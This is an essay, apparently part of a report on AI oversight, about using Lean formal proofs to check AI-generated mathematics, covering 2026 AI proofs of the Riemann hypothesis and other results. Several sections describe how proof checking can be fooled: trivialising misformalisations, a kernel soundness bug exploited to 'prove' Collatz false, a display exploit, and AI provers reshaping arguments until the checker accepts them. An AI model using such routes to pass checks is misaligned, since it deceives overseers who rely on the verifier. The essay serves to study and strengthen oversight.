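A model that has to write in Lean may fail on problems it could solve in prose, and this loss of capability would be the legibility tax of formal proof.

By the end of 2025, the best systems had largely closed this gap on competition problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes in Lean, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later a Lean system from Harmonic reached gold, as did systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that wrote proofs in prose. De Moura's talk also lists a score of 12 out of 12 for the company Axiom on the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for American undergraduates. These systems worked under different conditions, so the medals don't measure the gap precisely.

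Formal proofs still cover less at research level. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, Buzzard counts about 290 with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so at most about 250 papers, or a third of the release, could have a machine-checked main result. But he has the impression that OpenAI published before finishing some formalisations, so the missing ones may be due more to a lack of time than a lack of ability.

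For some work, requiring machine-checked proofs may even increase capability. Anthropic says that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new results, because Claude can test a hypothesis on a partial proof before building on it. This is an impression from the company's own projects, and no measured comparison supports it.

### Does the statement mean what its readers think?

An overseer who accepts a Lean proof still has to trust that the formal statement and its definitions are right, that the proof has no extra axioms or gaps, and that the kernel is sound. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), Buzzard turns these concerns into four questions to ask of any Lean code, especially AI-written code. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper.

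His example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The altered statement in effect requires two primes whose sum minus the target is 0, so 3 and 3 work for every even target from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks accepted the proof, even though the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 targets Karazoupis tested.

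Finding a proof is good evidence that the formal statement has no mistakes that would make it false, but it gives no evidence against mistakes that make it trivial. In autumn 2026 Axiom announced a formal proof of the whole classification of finite simple groups, going far beyond Feit and Thompson's part and the scattered certificates that existed before. About 5,600 lines of code determine what the theorem's statement means, including definitions of all the sporadic groups, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one sporadic group were defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, but an error in the definition of "simple" might not show up this way.

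Reading the definitions takes human time, and the amount of reading varies widely. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in a few lines, while the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Proving a second, plainer version of a statement can shorten the reading, as it did for the four-colour theorem. Building definitions into a library that experts have already checked also helps.

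Even when a formal proof has the right statement, it may not show that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system told to produce code that Lean accepts can change the argument until Lean accepts the code. Such a mismatch doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a reader who wants to reuse a step from the paper.

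Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns methods that must work for every possible text, so it doesn't show how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the published papers. Some intermediate theorems covered only the special cases the proof needed, and others used different definitions. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error.

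### Does the code compile?

Buzzard next asks whether somebody other than the author has run the code. When he tried to run the Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the result until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling the proof there took nearly 20 times as long as compiling all of Mathlib. He also advises running AI-written code in a sandbox, since in theory it could delete the user's files.

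A proof that compiled once may not compile later. *The Footprint Moved*, an article on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, applies Buzzard's questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled because Lean had changed since the agents wrote them. An overseer who wants to repeat a check later has to record which version of Lean to use.

### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

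Lean lets authors leave holes in a proof while they work on it. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces newcomers to `sorry`, which stands in for an unfinished proof. Lean prints a warning but lets the author build on the unproved statement, even if it is 2 = 3. An author can also add the desired result as an *axiom*, a statement that needs no proof.

A single Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Naskrecki points out in *Introduction to Lean* that the command also exposes any use of `sorry`, because Lean records the placeholder inside the proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and anything else on the list needs an explanation. The Fermat proof uses only those three.

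This is enough if the author is honest, but code can also interfere with the display. Lean's reference manual treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. It recommends checking them with *comparator*, a separate program that tests whether the code proves a statement the reader supplies. Using *comparator* confirmed that Anthropic had proved Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

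Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why Lean's on-screen display isn't enough to establish that a proof has been checked. The security company found a flaw in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and used it to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem with the blue marks that indicate a checked proof. The flaw was outside the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

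### Is the kernel sound?

Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in the kernel. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar showed that this is possible by publishing a proof, written with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The proof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

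De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean lets authors define new types of object from existing ones, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by building an auxiliary version of it. If the definition had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter dropped out of the auxiliary version and the kernel did not check it. An author could hide a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction from it. Because every statement follows from a contradiction, the author could then make the kernel accept any statement.

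The exploit needed code that sent the definition straight to the kernel, because the part of Lean that authors normally use would have caught the bad expression. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's long proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. According to Lean's release note (2026), the bug could also defeat the comparator.

A second, independently written kernel called nanoda should have rejected the proof, because it checked the spot that Lean's kernel missed. But the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Somebody had already publicly reported the nanoda bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

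In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival system Isabelle, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, described some. An OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity model to search Lean's kernel for other mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the model found. Nobody had relied on these bad proofs, but they are a fair test of what happens when a capable system looks for weaknesses.

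Lean's notes on a later bug describe another bad proof that got past nanoda too, though the developers believed a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it. Lean4lean had shared the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the design. Using different checkers helps, but their mistakes aren't independent, and a prover that can test its work against all of them may find a bad proof that they all accept.

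In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, attributes the run of bugs in 2026 to AI models becoming very good at finding them. He had not yet seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. He responded to the bugs by having Claude write a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof of its soundness under his close supervision. Lean has included con-leche since October. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a set of theorems, they can't contradict one another, provided set theory is consistent.

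Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so the argument is slightly circular. Con-leche could also fail if the compiler used to build it has a bug. Breitner therefore wrote a second version in another language, with a proof that it follows the same checking method. A compiler error would get through only if it occurred in both languages. The extra assurance does not make checking slower. Con-leche executes about two-thirds as many instructions as the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

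Even if the kernel were perfect, we would still have to trust the logic it implements. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when an extension of standard set theory is. The extension adds the assumption that certain very large infinities exist. A mathematician who already accepts the extended theory takes no further risk by trusting Lean's logic. A flaw in the logic is a remote worry compared with a mistaken definition or a bug in the code.

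### Verified software

Formal proof has also spread outside mathematics, mainly to computer programs. Examples include Con-leche and a version of zlib, a widely used file-compression program, that an AI system translated from C into Lean. The system also proved that if you compress a file below a certain size and then decompress the result, you get the original file back. De Moura presents this theorem as the statement of the program's correctness.

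This guarantee is useful, and testing could never establish it for every file. But it is weaker than it looks, because a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. The new version also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which, unlike the theorem, give a reason to think it does what people want.

kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an attack on the program with 105 million automatically generated inputs over about 19 hours. The attack found no error in the proved code. It did find a flaw in Lean's *runtime*, the software that the finished program needs in order to run, that let data overflow the memory set aside for it. It also found that some inputs could crash the program, in a part where nobody had stated what it should do. A user of the program would have been exposed to both problems, although the theorem was true.

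A proof described as "verified" can also have gaps. In a dispute with the developers of a cryptographic library, Symbolic Software (2026) reports an error in the library's formal description of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. Comparing the code with that description should have exposed the error, but the developers had told the proof tool to assume this part of the proof, much as `sorry` does in Lean, so the tool never made the comparison. The project's status page still listed the part as verified. This is Symbolic Software's account of the dispute, but asking Buzzard's questions about the statement and about gaps would have revealed a problem of this kind.

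Formal proof suits programs well when people agree on what the programs should do and need the same kind of answer many times. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives the example of Amazon's cloud storage, where automatic solvers answer questions about security settings a billion times a day. Somebody has to decide how to express such a question in logic, but can then reuse that decision for every customer.

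### Questions with no formal statement

Most questions people ask AI systems have no agreed formal statement. Suppose a company asks a model which of two suppliers to choose. Lean could confirm that the model added the prices correctly and that neither contract exceeds the budget. To confirm that the recommended supplier is better, somebody would have to define "better" precisely, including how much a late delivery costs and how likely one is. Two managers might define it differently, and the proof would be valid for either definition.

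A formal proof also can't establish the facts it starts from. If the model assumes that a supplier delivers on time in 98% of cases, a proof can derive the expected cost from this figure but can't show that the figure is true. Adding it as an axiom would at least make the assumption visible, and the company could then check it against delivery records. The kernel guarantees only the steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, and for a choice like this one, a wrong answer is most likely to come from the assumptions.

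## The AI proofs of 2026: accepted before they were understood

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Mathematicians could confirm some of these results within a day by running the proofs through a kernel, but had to wait much longer to learn why they were true. This table compares four cases.

| Result | Published material | Who or what checked it | Time taken | What people understood |
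|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | A four-page announcement and 17.5 million lines of Lean | Several kernels, with dozens of people compiling the code | About a day | The outline within days, but not the hardest step |
| OpenAI's 722 papers, 6 October | Written papers, fewer than half with Lean code | Nobody had checked them all | Unfinished in mid-November | Varies by paper |
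| Quantum Yang–Mills theory, 26 October | A machine-checked proof | A program and five outside experts | The experts accepted it in November | Enough for the experts to recognise the earlier work behind it |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | A machine-checked refutation | Lean | Checked before release | Enough for researchers to find simpler proofs within days |

### The Riemann hypothesis

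The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of one million. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the points where the *zeta function* equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. The positions of these points determine how large the error can be.

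Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model, but no written version of it. His announcement mentioned a draft of more than 250,000 pages that was too unreadable to post, and *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) was among the sources that repeated the figure. Three days after the release, Alpöge admitted that the 250,000-page draft was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (自由時報, 2026) reports that Alpöge apologised but stood by the result.

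Two independent kernels had accepted the whole proof before midnight on the day of the release, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published the next day, answers the four questions that Buzzard had posed the week before. The question about the formal statement of the theorem was easy because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted version of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on definitions written by Claude. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and two programs confirmed that the theorem was the one in Mathlib. The kernels then checked the exported file, which contains no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere with the check.

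Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. A second kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on and found no errors. The kernels did the checking, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. This matters because Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, and the work being checked was Claude's.

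On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another claimed proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems, which they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo's argument was soon in doubt even though an expert could read it, while hardly anyone who knew of the checks on Alpöge's proof doubted that it was right, though nobody had read it.

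### What people understood after two weeks

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three AI-assisted results from that day, starting with the most "digested". All three had Lean proofs. The first, about fluids without friction, came with a paper that people could read. The second, about fluids with friction, came with a rough paper whose general strategy was clear. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

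Mathematicians soon worked out its overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into three steps, which use sums over the primes that measure how far they stray from their expected spread:

1. For any small number ε, a suitable combination of these sums stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x in some range from Y to Y^(3/2). Such ranges exist however large Y has to be.
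2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the combination above this limit somewhere in these ranges, if ε is small enough. There are therefore no zeros on that side.
3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side. There are therefore none on the left either.

Specialists already understood the methods behind the second and third steps. The difficulty is in the first step, which chains together about √x copies of a construction called a *theta lift*. When x is a million, the chain has about a thousand copies.

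Alpöge expected others to shorten the proof quickly, and within days the Lean community had removed about a fifth of the code. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten version. Rubinstein puts its compact edition at about 76,000 lines and its readable edition at 300,000, but Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counts 478,000 lines in the readable one. Six kernels accepted the compact edition the next day in a five-hour run.

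Cutts estimates that reading the original code would take more than 13 years of full-time work. At the same speed, and assuming lines of the same length, the compact edition would take about 16 working days. Neither figure includes time to think about the text.

Lean made this rewriting much safer than it would have been on paper. Dehaye reports that contributors merged more than 6,000 changes in a week, at up to 460 an hour. Referees could not have reviewed an argument that was changing so fast, but contributors could rerun the kernel to check whether the proof still worked. Progress then slowed. After the rewritten version arrived, contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes but reduced the number of definitions and theorems the result needs by only 1.5%.

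Written explanations took longer. Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had used three AI tools to write a 265-page guide, which reduces the first step to thirteen hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the theorem but also left out the proof of the crucial bound. Both accounts explain why the theorem follows from the first step, but they still rely on Lean for the first step.

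### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's October release contained far more results, and people checked them much less thoroughly. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) says OpenAI claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI says its models spent an average of three hours on each result. Every paper in the release lists the company as its author.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Xena Project's estimate, but the code doesn't always prove the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. DeMillo and Lipton write that OpenAI described 162 papers as machine-verified, which is far fewer than 45%. The lower figure may leave out papers whose code is incomplete, but neither source explains the difference.

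McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports downloading all the formal proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. This check is useful, but it doesn't test whether the formal statements match the papers. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet answered all four of his questions, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

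OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for machine checking. Between 55% and 60% of all the papers lacked Lean code, so if errors were equally common with and without it, three faulty papers would all lack it about one time in five. The coincidence would be even less surprising if one mistake had spread from one paper to the other two. The retractions also don't give an error rate, because they include only mistakes that people have found.

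### Yang–Mills theory and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that it is in October, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The result solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each full solution.

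The experts could also judge whether OpenAI had credited earlier work, which a kernel can't do because it has no information about who first had an idea. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accept the proof but object that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. Proper credit benefits the earlier researchers, and it also shows readers who want to understand the proof which papers to study.

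The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about the problem 3-SAT. The solver has to make n yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices, or show that this is impossible. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that any method's running time must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

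People understood this result much faster than they did the Riemann proof. One likely reason is that a single sufficiently fast algorithm is enough to refute the hypothesis. Once researchers knew such an algorithm existed, they could look for a simpler version or a simpler argument that it works.

### Proof as a social process

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, teach it and use it in their own work, and not merely because somebody has derived it from axioms. A formal proof that a computer program is correct goes through none of this, so the three concluded that formal verification could never do for programs what ordinary proofs do for mathematics.

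In November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton applied the argument to OpenAI's release under three heads, which they call specification, regress and utility.

*Specification* is the problem of checking the definitions. Leonhard Euler's formula says that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians argued for about a hundred years before they precisely defined the solids the formula covers. An AI system that writes its own definitions could give a flawless proof about the wrong objects, and people might need days to notice.

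This is a serious problem for results such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, but a much smaller one for the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already stated in Mathlib. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that for truly interesting theorems, definitions will need revising so constantly that formal provers will always report failure. Their paper treats the Riemann hypothesis as unproved, but the proof of the hypothesis passed its checks within a day of its release.

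*Regress* is the problem of who checks the checker. A mathematician who relies on a Lean proof also relies on Lean's kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. DeMillo and Lipton worry most about shared libraries, where one false theorem could let people prove anything. If AI systems add millions of theorems that nobody reads, a false one may go unnoticed while other proofs come to depend on it.

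DeMillo and Lipton also include the AI model among the things a mathematician must trust. This is a mistake, because a kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it. The rest of the chain does carry risk, as the bug in Lean's kernel showed. Using six kernels reduces this risk for the compact Riemann proof but doesn't remove it.

But human readers are fallible too. They accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, and group theorists used the classification for about twenty years before its proof was complete. Machine checking also makes mistakes easier to repair. If somebody finds another bug in a kernel, the developers can fix it and recheck the old proofs, which nobody can do with a century of journal articles. Rechecking the compact Riemann proof would take only hours.

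DeMillo and Lipton's argument from *utility* would apply even if checking were perfect. They say that a kernel gives a mathematician only one bit of information, whether the proof passed. A readable proof also gives people techniques for other problems and helps students learn to think about the subject. Even a wrong proof is sometimes valuable, because refuting it leads to new mathematics.

Just learning whether a conjecture is true can be very useful, however. DeMillo and Lipton hold that interesting results which depend on a conjecture remain valid whether or not the conjecture is true. Many published theorems had the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, this problem has no fast algorithm". They are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the problem is hard. Researchers needed to know this even if they couldn't follow the refutation of the hypothesis. But they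 had to understand the earlier papers to find out what in them was still useful. Many proofs of this kind show how a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for another, and that result still holds.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and refereeing, concludes that the 1979 authors were right that acceptance is social but wrong about what the social process would come to focus on. The Riemann case supports this. Dozens of people compiled the code, compared results and agreed on a public statement. They concentrated on the theorem's statement and the checking programs, and relied on the kernels to check the argument.

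DeMillo and Lipton propose a test for AI companies. A company should choose one theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions. This would be a good way to find out whether anyone understands a result, but a poor way to find out whether it is true. Alpöge, who had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved, might well have failed the test on the day the proof came out.

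### Belief on authority

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that people have checked in Lean, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls believing them on that basis "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step until the argument forces them to accept it. These roles are close to those in a prover-verifier game. Friedman complains that by using Lean as the sceptic, people lose what they would have gained from playing that role themselves.

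One of his examples, from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. A reader who doubts this can try to picture a third point and, by failing, come to see that the claim must be true. Mathematicians who test their own ideas this way for years develop an intuition for which assumptions a problem needs. Friedman describes an expert who identified, in one conversation, conditions that had taken Friedman and his advisor months to find. Running a kernel doesn't give mathematicians the practice that builds this intuition.

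De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs are special because they give reasons for belief that don't rest on anyone's word. A reader can in principle check a proof alone, provided it is intelligible and people can share it. The two also expect a proof to convey the ideas that make the theorem true. Alpöge's code does none of this for a human reader. Cutts recounts that a year before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof at all, and didn't care whether one existed.

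Whether to call the code a proof is partly a choice of words. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already have to trust one another outside their own fields. A group theorist who uses the classification of finite simple groups relies on more than a hundred authors, far more people than someone who runs two kernels on the compact Riemann proof and reads the statement. The person checking the Riemann proof has better reasons to believe her theorem, in the sense that fewer things could make it false. But the group theorist can look up any step and find out why it holds, at least while some experts still know the methods, and this is hard to do with code that nobody has explained.

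Friedman's point about authority applies to every overseer in the sense used here, since an overseer who couldn't have produced an answer has to rely on something else to judge it. The important questions are how often that authority is wrong and whether the prover can influence it. A kernel does well on both, because its bugs are publicly recorded and the style of a proof doesn't affect the result. An AI model that reads a written proof does worse. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to attack a promising argument before reading it critically. Their objections save time, but their agreement doesn't count as confirmation, because models don't make independent mistakes.

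Idrissi also warns that a good record can go out of date. A system may do worse after an update, on a new subject or on a different selection of problems. Overseers who stop checking a system because it has been reliable also stop collecting evidence that it still is.

### Knowing that and knowing why

In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard agrees with the critics that the deepest AI proofs give little clue to where the new ideas are, though he writes that they give "super-human confidence" in their correctness. McBurnett quotes him as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". He defends Lean on the grounds that a properly tested proof is an important signal of whether a theorem is true, even if it offers little else.

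Peter Scholze says mathematicians didn't really learn anything from the discovery of elliptic curves of rank 30 and 31, although they now know such curves exist. The *rank* of an elliptic curve, a type of equation, measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they also explained the geometry behind it. The newer curves came with only their equations.

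In *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, March 2026), Fortnow asked readers whether they would be satisfied by a Lean proof of P ≠ NP that they couldn't understand. P ≠ NP means that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. He wasn't sure what formal proof adds apart from certainty.

The value of a proof that nobody understands depends on what people believed beforehand. Most computer scientists already assume that P ≠ NP, so such a proof would change few of their plans, and they would want a proof mainly for the explanation. Many of them had also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and even an unreadable refutation of it would have been worth having, because they could then have stopped relying on a false assumption.

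People can still come to understand a result after a machine has checked it, and the critics' case is weaker if they deny this. Alpöge's proof shrank to less than a hundredth of its original length in five days, and simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared even faster. Terence Tao calls this later work *digestion*. According to McBurnett, Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for explaining results and finding the right proofs.

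AI proofs may still be harder to digest than human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs with those in Euclid's *Elements*. Two AI runs were nearly twice as similar in their citations as an AI proof and a human one, and this pattern held across different models. If AI systems habitually prove things differently from people, better writing alone may not make their proofs easy to follow. But Euclid's geometry is very different from current research, where the difference between AI and human proofs could be larger or smaller.

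### Human attention

Proofs used to be scarce, but AI systems can now produce them so easily that the shortage is of time among people who can read them. At three hours each, OpenAI's models took about 2,200 hours to produce its 722 results. If an expert needed two weeks to study each paper, reading them all would take one person about 29 years. DeMillo and Lipton object that the company in effect asked mathematicians to do this work unpaid and put aside their own research.

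After machines check the proofs, somebody still has to find the useful results, connect them to what people already know and explain them. Idrissi points out that mathematicians had too many papers to absorb even before AI wrote any, but the problem is now much larger.

The way researchers claim credit may delay understanding further. Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that they have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, so that they can claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Once a theorem has been claimed, its proof may never be written out. Bessis (2026) recounts in *The fall of the theorem economy* that, after leaving academia, he announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would do it, but now thinks that by claiming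 the result he removed the incentive.

This hardly mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, because so many people wanted to understand it. It may matter for less famous problems among OpenAI's 722 papers, where a mathematician could spend months explaining a theorem already credited to a company. In September, an independent advisory group that includes three Fields medallists recommended that AI companies help pay for people to study their results, according to Xena.

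### What an overseer needs to know

An overseer with little time should first ask what decision depends on the answer. Anyone who wants to use a result exactly as stated only needs to know that it is true. For example, mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Once the kernels accepted Alpöge's proof, those theorems no longer depended on an unproved assumption, and the mathematicians who proved them didn't need to know anything about theta lifts.

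An overseer needs to know why a statement is true to draw conclusions that go beyond it. Suppose a company schedules deliveries by solving large 3-SAT problems, and hears that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The company can conclude that the time needed doesn't have to grow exponentially, but it can't tell whether a new algorithm would save it any time. An algorithm that took 2^(100√n) steps on a problem with n variables would refute the hypothesis, yet it would be slower than trying all 2ⁿ combinations until n passed 10,000. To decide whether to change its software, the company needs somebody who understands the algorithm, or at least a test on its own problems.

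Deciding whether to trust the same system with the next task takes another kind of evidence. OpenAI's models wrote both the papers whose theorems Lean accepted and the three that the company retracted, so one verified theorem is weak evidence that the next unverified one is correct. An overseer can learn more from a record of how often the system's unchecked answers turn out to be right. Even a proof that everybody understands doesn't rule out that the system is pursuing some other aim.

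These distinctions are easiest to make in mathematics, where a kernel can establish that something is true without anyone knowing why. For a question with no formal statement, such as which supplier a company should choose, the overseer often has to follow the reasons to judge whether the answer is right. If it gives up readable reasons there, it also loses its means of catching mistakes, unless it can test the answer some other way or safely wait to see the outcome.

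## Calculating when the loss is worth paying

A company that asks an AI system thousands of similar questions may have to choose between a model that is right more often and one whose answers it can check more reliably. The choice depends on how often each model is right, how well the verifier tells right answers from wrong ones, and how much harm a mistake does.

Let a be the probability that the model is right. The verifier accepts right answers at rate c and wrong ones at rate f, the false acceptance rate. A right answer that the company uses is worth V, a wrong one that it uses costs L, and checking an answer costs k. The average value per question is then:

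a·c·V − (1 − a)·f·L − k

Rejected answers add nothing, because the company doesn't use them.

Suppose the company gains $100 (V) from each right answer it uses and loses $500 (L) on each wrong one, and checking is free. A checkable model is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, the company uses 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so it gains $5,400 and loses $2,000, for a net gain of $3,400. If it instead uses every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time, it gains $8,000 and loses $10,000, for a net loss of $2,000.

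### Three comparisons

The accuracies come from Kirchner and colleagues' model, which scored 60% with checkability training and 80% without it. The values of c and f, here and below, are only illustrative. All three comparisons assume that checking uses no resources.

The checkable model is worth 0.54V − 0.04L per question, and the more accurate model, used unchecked, is worth 0.8V − 0.2L. Choosing the checkable model gives up 0.26V in right answers and avoids 0.16L in mistakes, so it is better when L is more than 1.625 times V.

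The company could also check the more accurate model, although its answers are harder to read. Suppose the verifier still accepts 90% of the right answers but also 40% of the wrong ones. This option is worth 0.72V − 0.08L, so the checkable model is better only when L exceeds 4.5V. Even a poor check on the more accurate model makes the accuracy loss much harder to justify.

Third, suppose a translator rewrites the accurate model's solutions so that the verifier accepts only 10% of the wrong ones, without reducing accuracy. This option is worth 0.72V − 0.02L, which is more than either of the other checked options for any positive V and L.

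The company can also choose not to use AI answers, an option worth zero. The last column shows how large the loss from a mistake can be before that option becomes the better choice.

| Option | Value per question | Better than no answer when |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, unchecked | 0.80V − 0.20L | L is below 4V |
| Accurate model, checked | 0.72V − 0.08L | L is below 9V |
| Checkable model, checked | 0.54V − 0.04L | L is below 13.5V |
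| Accurate model with translator, checked | 0.72V − 0.02L | L is below 36V |

On these figures, without a translator, the unchecked model is best when L is below about 0.67V, and the accurate model with a check is best from there to 4.5V. Giving up 20 points of accuracy for the checkable model is worthwhile only when L is between 4.5V and 13.5V. Above 13.5V, the company should not use a model.

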